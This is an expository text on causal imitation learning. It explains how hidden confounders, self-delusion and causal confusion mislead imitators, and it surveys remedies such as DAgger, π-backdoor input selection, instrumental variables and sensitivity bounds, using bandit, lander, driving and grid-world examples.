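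The same network can label the expert's flights, because a key has the same effect whoever presses it. Labelling them this way discards some valid information, since the expert's choices also reveal the setting, but the network can often do without it. With the lander's odds of 24 to 1 for each press, if three side-key presses all fire the engines they would fire under the normal setting, the odds in favour of that setting are about 13,000 to 1.

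On a new lander, the trained imitator alternates between inferring the controls and acting, as in the bandit's sampling procedure, but uses learned networks instead of known probabilities. This works only if the imitator can recover from its early wrong guesses. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a robot that pushes an object out of its own reach, after which no expert's policy can finish the task. They suggest allowing several attempts with the same hidden value and resetting the environment between them.

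The revised version also describes an algorithm for learners that cannot explore. It first fits a model to the expert's flights, using a hidden label to explain both the movements and the key presses. It then uses the dynamics part of that model to simulate flights with a pilot who doesn't know the label, and trains a separate inference network on the simulated flights. These flights replace real exploration, so they are only as accurate as the dynamics learned from the expert. Vuorio and colleagues describe this as a harder learning problem in practice.

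### Tests on a bandit, a lander and two robots

Ordinary cloning had learned the conditional policy on the five-armed bandit. The new method's learner explored the same bandit by pulling arms at random. Over ten training runs, its behaviour closely matched the exact interventional policy, both on the expert's recorded games and in games it played itself. Vuorio and colleagues generated new expert games for every update, so a shortage of demonstrations can't explain the difference between the two methods. However, the new method needed exploration data and more training steps than ordinary cloning.

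The new method also predicted the expert's recorded pulls better than ordinary cloning did. During training it labels each game using all hundred rounds, so even its predictions for the opening rounds use information from later ones. The conditional policy is still the best possible predictor of the expert's next pull given only the game so far. An imitator in the middle of a game can't see later rounds, so the better score doesn't show that it will play better.

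The other tests used the lander and two simulated robots, with five or six training runs for each method:

| Task | What only the expert knows | What the imitator can observe | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Whether the side-engine keys are swapped | How the craft moves, with 15% of actions replaced at random | 500 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | The target speed | Whether it is running too fast or too slow, with 20% of readings randomised | 1,000 |
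| Ant, a four-legged walker | The position of the goal | The distance and direction to the goal, with random error | 200 |

In each task, the expert's actions are correlated over time in a way that can cause self-delusion in an imitator. The cheetah's expert moves smoothly towards the target speed, so the recent trend in its speed predicts what it will do next. A cloned imitator may extend a trend that it started by accident. The ant's expert heads straight for the goal from the start, so its direction shows where the goal is. An imitator that starts in a guessed direction may wrongly take that direction as evidence of where the goal is.

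Vuorio and colleagues compared their method with ordinary cloning by a network with memory and with two established methods. DAgger (dataset aggregation) queries the expert for the action it would take in situations the imitator has reached. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the imitator when that network fails. Like exploration, GAIL requires the imitator to practise in the environment, but it doesn't require querying the expert.

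The new method learned interventional policies in every task and reduced the damage that confounding did to ordinary cloning. The comparison with GAIL is less informative than the others because GAIL worked only after considerable adjustment. It needed 64 episodes between updates instead of 16, and it did better when the second network received the states the imitator reached but not its actions.

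The cheetah task comes from *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022), which reported that cloning got worse when the network could see the last five steps, whereas DAgger did not suffer a sharp drop. In that version, the too-fast or too-slow reading was always correct. When Vuorio and colleagues ran it, ordinary cloning did as well as DAgger. They suggest that the earlier cloning network may have had too few demonstrations to cope with unfamiliar situations, in which case the test measured something other than confounding. In their own version, they randomised a fifth of the readings to make the imitator's observations less informative, since that is when treating its own actions as evidence does the most harm.

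The lander's hidden setting is also about as simple as a confounder can be, since it has only two values and stays fixed for a whole flight. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports that ordinary cloning and GAIL seldom or never reached the goal in harder simulated mazes with hidden wind or tremors. The paper's own remedy requires a causal diagram of the task.

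### Asking the expert what it would have done

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) to help imitators recover in unfamiliar situations, and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. The learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation reached, and the learner retrains on all the expert actions collected so far.

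The same procedure removes self-delusion, because the actions in the history are now the learner's own. The learner predicts the expert's answer $a^*$ from a history that it produced without knowing $\theta$. The best possible prediction is

$$P(a^* \mid h_t) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h_t)\,\pi_{\text{exp}}(a^* \mid s_t, \theta),$$

and for the learner's own histories $P(\theta \mid h_t)$ equals $w_t(\theta)$, by the same cancellation as in exploration. The learner therefore arrives at the interventional policy without ever modelling the hidden setting or the dynamics.

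In practice, DAgger often begins by letting the expert make some of the moves. Vuorio and colleagues started with the expert in control and gradually handed over to the imitator. Early histories therefore contain the expert's informed actions, so the argument applies fully only once the imitator makes all the moves and training no longer relies on those histories.

Ortega and colleagues describe a similar scheme using two kinds of teaching signal. With factual teaching, the learner predicts what it will observe next and is penalised depending on what it then observes. With counterfactual teaching, the learner chooses an action, the expert reveals what it would have done instead, and the learner is penalised for having given the expert's action a low probability. The expert's answer never enters the history, and what happens next depends on the learner's action.

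Suppose the game with a prize in one box and a frog in the other has two rounds, and the prize stays where it is. The learner picks a box at random, so it sometimes sees a frog, which it would never see if it only watched the expert. When it opens box 1, the expert's answer before the contents appear is "box 1" in half of the games and "box 2" in the other half, so the learner finds that its own choice doesn't predict the expert's answer. If a frog then appears, the expert's answer for the next round is always "box 2", so the learner learns to switch.

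Old recordings cannot provide this signal. If the learner opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what the learner would have found. The learner also can't continue from another recording in which the expert opened box 2, because the prize may have been in a different place in that game. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a data set containing every possible sequence would have this problem. They called training from recordings alone an open problem and said it would need assumptions about the confounder. The recurrence theorem provides one such set of assumptions.

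Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result about methods that train on the learner's own behaviour, including DAgger and, in theory, GAIL. If the history eventually reveals the hidden context and early mistakes can be corrected, a learner that eventually matches the expert closely enough on its own histories will earn the same average reward over a long episode. The corresponding guarantee for cloning adds up all the errors made along the way, and in some problems early errors do reduce the reward by that much. In their version of the five-armed bandit, a slight change in the noise could make the difference between a conditional imitator that matched the expert and one that still did no better than chance after 2,000 rounds.

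An imitator cannot learn, by asking questions or exploring, to do something that an informed expert has no reason to do. In the tiger problem, an expert who knows where the tiger is never listens at the doors. When asked for advice, it names a door, so an imitator that copies its answers picks one at random and loses 45 points on average. If listening were perfectly reliable and carried a one-point penalty, an agent could listen once, open the right door and gain a net nine points. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) therefore infer what the expert values instead of copying its actions. They then assume a penalty for gathering information and compute a plan for an agent that starts out ignorant. When this assumption made listening as attractive as finding the treasure, the agent never opened a door, and when it made listening less attractive,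 the agent listened less and found the treasure less often. Somebody also has to specify which actions are safe ways to gather information.

### Adding noise to the demonstrators

If nobody can answer questions, it may still be possible to change how the demonstrators behave while they are being recorded. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) propose this in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, for teams of simulated agents whose intentions are hidden. Each agent's action comes from the mixture

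$$P^{\sigma}(a \mid s) = (1-\sigma)\,\pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s) + \sigma\,\zeta(a),$$

where $\zeta$ is a source of random actions unrelated to the agent's intention and $\sigma$ is the share of actions drawn from it.

Ghosh and colleagues trained models to predict what would happen next in three tasks, including one where agents pass each other in a narrow corridor, and tested them on agents that behaved very differently from the demonstrators. Prediction errors fell steadily as the noise level $\sigma$ increased, by up to a factor of about a hundred in a navigation task. Collecting more demonstrations at the same noise level made little difference. Their method also estimates a diagram of causes and effects, but when the agents could observe everything, a model without the diagram did just as well on the same data.

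Their setting differs from the lander's because they assume that an agent's intention affects the next state only through the agents' actions, whereas the wiring of the lander's keys changes what an action does. If the state and every agent's actions were recorded, intentions would not bias the predictions. Perfect demonstrators are a problem mainly because they leave out many combinations of state and action, which violates positivity, and noise fills these in. The result is also a model of the environment, which isn't enough by itself to predict what the expert would do.

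Noise could still help with the lander by bringing its demonstrations closer to recurrence. If a tenth of the expert's key presses were random, each of the four actions would occur at least 2.5% of the time in every state, or about a dozen times in a 500-step flight. This would work only if the record included the key that was actually pressed. The simulator's own random actions instead make each press less informative about the wiring, because the record includes the pilot's choice and not the action that replaced it.

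In Ghosh and colleagues' analysis, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to $\sigma^{-n}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $n$ is the number of agents. They prove this only for problems small enough to write out as tables. At a noise level of 10%, four agents would need a thousand times as many demonstrations as one. More noise reduces the number needed, but very high levels made some of the models worse at handling new layouts. Random actions can also cause damage outside a simulator, and Ghosh and colleagues advise against adding them uniformly there without a separate safety system.

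## Driving by imitation when the human driver hears and sees more

The wiring of the lander's keys stays the same for a whole flight, so an imitator can infer it from experience. On the road, a horn sounds for a second and the driver reacts at once, but a self-driving car that learned from video has to act on what its cameras show at that moment.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example with three views of the traffic: ahead, behind and to the side. Each view is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a horn sounds when their sum is odd. The driver brakes when the horn sounds, which is always correct. An imitator with cameras on every side never hears the horn, but it can add up the three views and brake whenever the driver does. Without side cameras, the other two views don't help predict the horn, so every policy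 succeeds half the time.

### When copying reproduces the expert's results

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, ask when an imitator can do as well as an expert who saw more. Their main example uses highway drone footage that shows cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front. The human driver reacts to that light and always succeeds. An imitator that exactly matches how often the driver takes each action in each recorded situation succeeds half the time.

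They call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can compute, from the recorded distribution, a policy $\pi$ on its own inputs that satisfies

$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every model that fits the causal diagram. In other words, the imitator's results must have the same distribution as the expert's. The learner doesn't need to know how good those results are, which is useful because driving footage rarely includes a score.

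Imitation can succeed even when the effects of actions are not identifiable. Suppose the driver's use of the pedal ($x$) sets the speed ($w$), the speed determines how safe the journey is ($y$), and no hidden variable affects both pedal and safety. The footage shows pedal and speed, but nobody recorded safety, so no amount of footage can determine how safe a given speed is. If the imitator uses the pedal as often as the driver did, so that $\pi(x) = P(x)$, then

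$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = \sum_{x,w} P(x)\,P(w \mid x)\,P(y \mid w) = P(y).$$

The imitator is exactly as safe as the driver, whatever that level of safety is.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the chain is the same, but the outcome is recorded and a hidden fair coin affects both the driver's action and the outcome. The driver sees the coin and chooses the matching action. The variable $w$ equals the action nine times in ten, and the outcome is good when $w$ matches the coin. (In Zhang and colleagues' version, $w$ always equals the action. Here it sometimes differs so that every combination occurs, which the next formula requires.) The driver succeeds 90% of the time, while an imitator that can't see the coin succeeds 50% of the time under any policy.

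Yet the effects of the actions are identifiable here, by Pearl's front-door formula:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_w P(w \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid w, x')\,P(x').$$

The front-door formula combines the effect of the action on $w$ with the effect of $w$ on the outcome, and uses the driver's own action $x'$ to adjust for the coin. It gives 50% for both actions. The learner can therefore calculate exactly how far it will fall short of the driver, but it can't match the driver's performance.

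With other probabilities, the same graph does allow imitation. In a second example from Zhang and colleagues, the driver succeeds 82% of the time, and by the front-door formula, so does an imitator that always takes action 0. An imitator that copied the driver's action frequencies would succeed only 70% of the time. An imitator can use the front-door approach even if nobody recorded the outcome, as long as the action affects it only through some recorded variable. The imitator then tries to reproduce that variable's distribution.

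### Choosing which inputs to copy from

A learner that has only the diagram to go on can use the π-backdoor criterion to determine whether it can match the expert. It erases the arrows that leave the action, then looks for a set $Z$ of its own inputs that blocks every remaining path between action and outcome. If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert by copying $P(x \mid z)$. If not, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert in every model that fits the diagram. The test resembles the ordinary back-door criterion, but $Z$ may contain only variables the learner can observe before it acts.

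In the horn example, the three views together block every path. Without the side cameras, a path runs from the action back to the horn, back to the side view and on to the outcome, and no variable the learner observes can block it. The tail light opens a similar path. If the light affected the driver but had no other connection to the outcome, the learner could safely ignore it.

An extra input can make an imitator worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this on highway data to which they added the braking of a car on the left. In their diagram, the unseen tail light and the weather both affect whether that car brakes, and the weather also affects the outcome. This path from the tail light to the outcome is blocked at the left car's braking, because both influences point into it, but using that braking as an input opens the path. When an imitator used only the speed of the car in front, its distribution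 of outcomes differed from the expert's by 0.0018, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. When an imitator also used the left car's braking, the difference was 0.2937.

### Two decisions in a row

With several decisions, a later action can sometimes make up for an earlier one that the imitator had to guess. Kumor and colleagues give a graph that shows this, and an invented story makes it easier to follow. A driver hears a horn that reveals which neighbouring lane is clear ($U$). The driver drifts towards that side ($X_1$), which changes the car's position within its lane ($W$), then moves into the lane on whichever side the car has drifted to ($X_2$). Between the two actions, a side camera shows which lane is clear ($Z$). The outcome ($Y$) is good if the car enters the clear lane. The arrows are

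$$U \to X_1 \to W \to X_2 \to Y, \qquad U \to Z \to Y.$$

The sequential π-backdoor criterion works backwards from the last action:

1. Erase the arrow leaving $X_2$. One path to the outcome remains, $X_2 \leftarrow W \leftarrow X_1 \leftarrow U \to Z \to Y$, and $W$, $X_1$ or $Z$ would each block it. Choose $Z$, so that the imitator copies $P(X_2 \mid Z)$.
2. Redraw the graph to match the imitator's rule, replacing the arrow from $W$ to $X_2$ with one from $Z$ to $X_2$.
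3. Check $X_1$ in the new graph. It still moves the car within its lane, but that position no longer affects anything else. The first action can't change the outcome, so the imitator may drift either way.

If the imitator chose $W$ in step 1, it would copy the driver's actual rule and fail. The first action would still affect the outcome through $W$. Only $Z$ could block the path from $X_1$ through the horn, and the camera shows $Z$ too late. The imitator would drift at random, then treat its own drift as evidence of which lane was clear, and enter the wrong lane half the time. The conditional imitator made the same mistake with the five-armed bandit. If the camera image arrived only after the second action, no policy could match the driver.

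Kumor and colleagues prove that an imitator can be sure of matching the expert if and only if each action either has a suitable blocking set or, as here, no longer affects the outcome. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding the inputs. An older version of the back-door criterion, for estimating the effects of a sequence of actions, is satisfied by some graphs in which imitation is impossible.

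Using the wrong inputs usually did little harm in their simulations, which drew 10,000 random models for each of several graphs. In a graph where the second action can correct the first, the average result differed from the expert's by 0.04 percentage points with their method and by 0.26 points with every available input. Large failures, such as those in the horn and lane examples, occur only when the hidden variable has a strong influence. The criterion guards against the worst case but doesn't measure how likely it is.

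### Noise that lasts

Some confounders are invisible to the expert too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* gives the example of a quadcopter pilot flying in a steady wind, where the records contain the actual heading rather than the intended one. An imitator copies the deviations the wind caused along with the pilot's decisions, and does badly in different weather.

If the wind changed completely at every instant, it would only blur the data. The bias arises because the wind lasts, and so affects both where the aircraft is and what the log shows the pilot doing next. In an invented example, a drone is $z$ metres to the right of its course when a gust begins. The gust pushes it $e$ metres further right, to $s = z + e$. The pilot steers back by the full distance, but the gust is still blowing, so the recorded movement is

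$$a = -s + e = -z.$$

Suppose $z$ and $e$ are independent, with mean zero and equal variance. A linear regression of $a$ on $s$ then has a slope of −½, so the imitator models the pilot as correcting only half of each deviation.

The position before the gust provides a way out. When $z$ is one metre greater, the current position is on average one metre further right and the recorded movement is one metre further left. The ratio recovers the pilot's rule:

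$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, z)}{\mathrm{Cov}(s, z)} = -1.$$

A variable used in this way is an instrumental variable, or instrument. It must be independent of the hidden noise, be related to the current state, and affect the action only through that state. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022) derives two algorithms that use earlier parts of the trajectory as instruments. The approach depends on the noise eventually dying out, because if the same wind blew for the whole flight, every earlier position would reflect it too.

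### What the expert sees and what nobody sees

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, deal with both kinds of confounder at once. In their example of airline ticket prices, the pricing experts know about seasonal demand and special events, which the records omit. Operating costs also move the final price, but the experts don't know them when they set the profit margin. The model is

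$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert sees and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is noise that nobody sees. They assume that the noise is simply added to the action and that noise values $k$ steps apart are independent. The learner then looks for a policy $\pi_h$ on the history $h_t$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

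This means the policy's errors average to zero for every history that ended $k$ steps ago. That older history is the instrument, and the full history contains clues to what the expert saw.

The tests used simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots whose target speed changed during each episode. Each learner had 40 trajectories of 500 steps. Ordinary cloning did little better than a random policy, and adding the history did not help, because neither version corrected for the noise. An earlier instrument-based method removed much of the noise but had no information about the season or target speed, so it came second. The new method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and in the pricing task it had almost disappeared at a lag of 20 steps, because a history that old provides little information about the present.

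The two assumptions limit where the method applies. Shao and colleagues say that it doesn't suit much of healthcare, where confounders rarely just add to the action, and that one generally can't verify the value of $k$ from data. The instrument removes only the bias that the noise causes. The policy they aim for is still conditional, because it relies on a history that includes the expert's own actions.

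### A compass that the wind disturbs

The π-backdoor tests above involved only a few variables. Tagor and colleagues applied the criterion to simulated robots that take up to 2,000 steps to cross a maze. A four-legged ant robot walks through a hidden wind. The expert knows which way the ant is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. A humanoid robot is shaken by hidden tremors and has a vibration sensor's reading instead of its true velocity. In both cases, applying the criterion to the diagram excludes the unreliable sensor.

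Working out the inputs for every step of such a long episode would take too much computation, so Tagor and colleagues assume that causes act within a few steps and in the same way throughout. This lets them solve a short version of the problem and reuse the answer. They combine this approach with four imitation methods. Two, SQIL and IQ-Learn, estimate the long-term value of each action from the demonstrations and the imitator's own practice. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal, first with all available inputs and then with the inputs chosen from the diagram.

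| Maze | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0 / 77.9% | 0 / 74.1% | 0 / 90.7% | 0 / 84.3% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0 / 39.8% | 0 / 7.3% | 0 / 45.0% | 0 / 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4 / 10.4% | 0 / 0% | 0.1 / 24.7% | 2.4 / 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0 / 8.0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 8.0% | 0 / 3.0% |

The compass is the most likely reason every method failed in the ant mazes when given all the inputs, but it wasn't the only difference between the two versions of each method. The diagram-guided versions used selected readings from several steps, while the others used all the readings at each step. The earlier readings also helped, since most of the diagram-guided versions did clearly worse in the large ant maze without them. In the large humanoid maze, each imitator had only 100 attempts, so differences of a few points there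 mean little.

The failures appeared only when the wind changed, which also suggests that the compass caused them. During training, when the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, the versions with all the inputs performed about as well as the others, and sometimes better. An engineer who tested them in those conditions would have had no reason to remove the compass. That reason came from the diagram, which Tagor and colleagues assume somebody can draw correctly. The method also doesn't recover the ant's hidden orientation. They acknowledge that the condition for exact imitation isn't met here, and that the remaining inputs are only good enough to navigate by.

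When exact imitation is impossible, partial identification can still provide a guarantee. Suppose a driver always succeeds, and brakes 90% of the time when the cameras show a certain view. An imitator succeeds whenever it does what the driver would have done, so always braking in that view succeeds at least 90% of the time. Braking at random 90% of the time, to match the driver's frequency, guarantees only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. In the horn example without side cameras, the guaranteed minimum is 50%, which is also every policy's actual success rate. Tagor and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ruan and others that applies partial identification to sequences of decisions. With added assumptions about the reward, that method can let an imitator outperform its expert.

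### The light on the dashboard

An imitator can rely on the wrong signal even if it sees everything the expert saw. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, while one trained on the same images with the dashboard covered learns to brake for pedestrians. They call the first network's mistake causal confusion, because it misidentifies what caused the expert's action.

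Suppose obstacles appear for 20 frames at a time, with 20 clear frames in between, and the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 38 frames out of 40. It is wrong only when an obstacle appears and when it disappears. On the road, this policy would never start braking, because the light would never come on.

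To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues took five standard control tasks and added the expert's previous action to the input. In the video games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. The imitator's average score fell from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong and from 80.9 to 24.8 in the driving game UpNDown. Yet in Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves more accurately in recordings it had not trained on.

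Another group's experiments with simulated driving showed the same pattern. A network that saw the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove the car, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found which subset worked best when the network acted. This raised the Pong score to 11.6. In a simulated hopping task, the method removed most of the damage within tens of practice episodes, whereas GAIL needed about 1,500. The learner can also compare subsets by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, though this didn't work for the Atari games.

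Unlimited data can fix causal confusion but not self-delusion. In the dashboard example, the best possible predictor of the driver's action brakes for obstacles and ignores the light, because the recordings include a few frames in which the two do not appear together. An imitator that fits those frames well enough has the right policy. In the five-armed bandit, the best possible predictor is the conditional policy, which is the wrong policy.

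### Whether larger models help

This difference makes it plausible that scale would reduce causal confusion. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) report that it does in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They trained networks to play 3D video games from more than 8,300 hours of recorded human play. The networks receive the screen image and the player's previous actions as input, so they can learn to repeat the last action instead of using the image.

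They began with a toy version of the dashboard problem. The input showed whether there was an obstacle and whether the brake light was on, along with three random numbers. They measured how much more likely the network was to brake for an obstacle with the light off than for a light with no obstacle. Networks with more layers were faster to learn to brake for the obstacle rather than the light. A network with no hidden layers made no progress in training, although it could have represented the right rule.

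For the game-playing models, Yue and colleagues replaced some input frames with frames from another scene in the same game, left the past actions alone, and measured how much the predictions changed. They call this measure a causality score. They compared four models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 30 million to 500 million frames. The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest data set.

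The score measures how much a model relies on the picture, so a model that reacted to irrelevant scenery would also score well. Scores also kept rising after models had begun to overfit. Playing ability improved less steadily than the score. Averaged over only three runs each, lap times in a hovercraft race were 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds, from the smallest model to the largest. In a simple shooting game, hits scored minus hits taken, also averaged over three runs, were 24, 21, 28 and 37. In blind comparisons of recorded play, the researchers themselves preferred the largest model. These results are reasonable evidence that scale weakens the tendency to repeat past actions when the right signal is on the screen.

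Neither more data nor a larger network provides information about horns that nobody recorded. In the example without side cameras, the driver brakes half the time for every combination of front and rear views. More data makes the estimate of that frequency more precise, and a larger network can represent it more exactly. But the network's choice can depend only on its inputs and its own random numbers, which are unrelated to the horn, so it matches the driver's choice half the time.

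Shao and colleagues' limit on how far an imitator can fall behind its expert separates the two problems. For episodes of $T$ steps, the limit is

$$T^2(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the learning error, $\nu$ grows as the instrument weakens, $c$ depends on the noise, and $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's extra knowledge cannot be inferred from the history. More data and better training reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$.

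A larger model may still find traces of a hidden variable that a smaller one misses. If other cars slow down when a horn sounds, the front camera records their reaction, and a good enough network could learn to brake when they slow down. It could match the human driver only if it could always infer the horn from that reaction and the reaction appeared on camera before the car had to brake.

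## Grid worlds with a hidden wind and Atari games with a masked screen

A learner that can't recover what the demonstrator sensed can still work out a range for how well each action might turn out. The ranges for the two buttons at the door covered a single press. When actions come in sequence, each one also affects where the agent goes next, so uncertainty about one action spreads to the value of every action before it. Researchers have studied this problem in small grid worlds where only the demonstrator can feel the wind.

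*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses grids where an agent walks to a flag. The agent loses 0.1 points for an ordinary step, gains 0.2 for a coin, and loses 1 for stepping into lava, which also ends the episode. The wind pushes the agent only when the agent tries to move. If the agent steps right while the wind blows from the north, it lands one square to the right and one square down.

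### A step that was always safe

Suppose the agent stands on a square with clear floor to its right and lava diagonally below. On one board, the wind blows from the north 80% of the time and the air is still otherwise. One demonstrator crosses this stretch only in still air and waits whenever the wind blows. The records contain its position and moves, but not the wind.

Every recorded step to the right from this square ends safely, so $P(\text{lava} \mid \text{right}) = 0$. A learner that steps right without feeling the wind lands in the lava four times out of five, so $P(\text{lava} \mid do(\text{right})) = 0.8$. The naive learner expects to lose 0.1 points on the step, but the average loss is 0.82. An imitator that copies the demonstrator's frequencies waits more often before stepping, but 80% of its steps still end in lava. The best choice for an agent that can't feel the wind is a longer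 route along the left and bottom walls.

This is a confounded MDP, in which every step $h$ has the same four parts:

$$u_h \sim P(u), \quad x_h = \beta(s_h, u_h), \quad y_h = r(s_h, x_h, u_h), \quad s_{h+1} = \tau(s_h, x_h, u_h).$$

Here $u_h$ is the wind, $s_h$ the position, $x_h$ the demonstrator's move and $y_h$ the reward. The wind is drawn afresh at each step, so an imitator can't infer it from experience, whereas the lander's imitator could infer the wiring of its keys. Nor can an imitator be misled by treating its own past moves as evidence about the present wind, since even the demonstrator's past moves contain no such evidence. The learner's only problem is that it misjudges what its moves will do.

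### A limit on what the demonstrator could have known

The demonstrator beside the lava lets the wind decide everything. In other records, hidden information may only have nudged the choices. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a number $\Gamma$ (gamma) to limit the size of the nudge. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be how often the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ overall, and $\pi(a \mid s, u)$ how often it does so when the hidden variable has the value $u$. Their sensitivity model requires

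$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(a \mid s, u)\,/\,(1 - \pi(a \mid s, u))}{\pi(a \mid s)\,/\,(1 - \pi(a \mid s))} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

Knowing $u$ can multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma = 1$, the hidden variable had no influence on the choice of action. An analyst can't estimate $\Gamma$ from the records, because they omit $u$, so the analyst tries several values and looks for the one at which the conclusion changes.

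An invented example shows how the limits widen. Suppose the wind blows half the time, and the demonstrator steps right 75% of the time in still air and 25% of the time in wind. Stepping right in the wind always leads into lava. The demonstrator steps right half the time overall, and 25% of those recorded steps end in lava. The true risk for a learner that can't feel the wind is 50%. An analyst who has only the records, and assumes a value of $\Gamma$, gets the following ranges:

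| $\Gamma$ | How often the demonstrator might step right, depending on the hidden variable | Possible risk of lava if the learner steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 19% to 38% |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 17% to 50% |
| 5 | 17% to 83% | 15% to 55% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 12.5% to 62.5% |

The range first includes the true risk at $\Gamma = 3$, which is the actual strength of the wind's influence on this demonstrator. The last row gives the Manski range. If the learner accepts a risk of up to 30%, the records justify stepping right only if the learner believes that $\Gamma$ is below 1.4. No finite $\Gamma$ describes the first demonstrator, who never steps in the wind.

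The obvious way to extend this method to many steps is to correct each recorded step for how likely the demonstrator was to take it, then multiply the corrections together, but the result becomes too imprecise as steps are added. If the demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions and $\Gamma$ is 2, each correction can vary by a factor of two, so the product over 20 steps can vary by a factor of about a million. Kallus and Zhou avoid the product by using the long-run share of time an agent spends in each state. They have to assume that the agent's past actions don't affect the hidden variable, which is true of a fresh wind at every step and of a trait that never changes.

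One experiment tests the method on a three-by-three grid. The goal square gives a reward of 1 point and hazard squares give −0.3. A move normally succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise carries the agent east or west. When a strong westward wind blows, an agent trying to go east stays where it is, and any other move takes it west. The demonstrator senses the wind and changes its moves to stay off the hazard squares. The analyst wants to know the average reward of a policy that can't sense the wind.

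Kallus and Zhou computed limits on this average from a single record of 40,000 steps, for 25 values of $\Gamma$ between 1.10 and 5.47. The true limits can only move apart as $\Gamma$ grows, because every world allowed under a smaller $\Gamma$ is also allowed under a larger one. They prove that the limits are as tight as possible, meaning that each value between them occurs in some world consistent with the records and the chosen $\Gamma$. In shorter records, the estimated limits tended to be more biased when $\Gamma$ was large.

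In a simpler test with two states, the demonstrator chose a given action a quarter of the time under one hidden value and three quarters of the time under the other, so it appeared to choose evenly. The true value of the policy under study was 1.5, and the limits at $\Gamma = 3$ contained it in every version of the test. Computing the limits is hard even for small boards because the computation an exact method needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Kallus and Zhou therefore use an approximate search for all but the smallest problems.

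### The causal Bellman equation

Kallus and Zhou evaluate a policy that somebody has already chosen. To find a good policy, Li and colleagues start from the Bellman optimality equation, the standard tool for planning over many steps. For an agent that sets its own actions, it is

$$V^*_h(s) = \max_x \Big[ R(s,x) + \sum_{s'} T(s,x,s')\,V^*_{h+1}(s') \Big].$$

The value of a state is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from there on. It equals the expected reward $R$ of the best action plus the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities $T$. Planning starts at the last step, after which the value is zero, and works backwards.

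Both $R$ and $T$ describe what happens when the learner sets the action. The records contain only $\tilde R$ and $\tilde T$, the average reward and next-state frequencies in cases where the demonstrator chose that action. Li and colleagues therefore split the cases for each action $x$ into two groups, as for the buttons at the door:

- In a share $P(x \mid s)$ of cases, the demonstrator chose $x$ anyway, so the recorded averages apply.
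- In the remaining share, $P(\neg x \mid s)$, the demonstrator did something else. The reward from $x$ could have been at most $b$, the largest possible reward, and the next state could have been at best the most valuable one.

Putting the two groups together gives the causal Bellman optimality equation, whose solution $\overline V$ is never below the true value:

$$\overline V_h(s) = \max_x \Big[ P(x \mid s)\Big(\tilde R(s,x) + \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s,x,s')\,\overline V_{h+1}(s')\Big) + P(\neg x \mid s)\Big(b + \max_{s'} \overline V_{h+1}(s')\Big) \Big].$$

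Beside the lava, the demonstrator steps right 20% of the time and waits the other 80%, receiving a reward of −0.1 either way. If the highest possible reward is 0.2, the upper limit on the immediate reward is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14 for stepping right and 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04 for waiting. An agent that chose the action with the higher limit would step right and probably end up in the lava.

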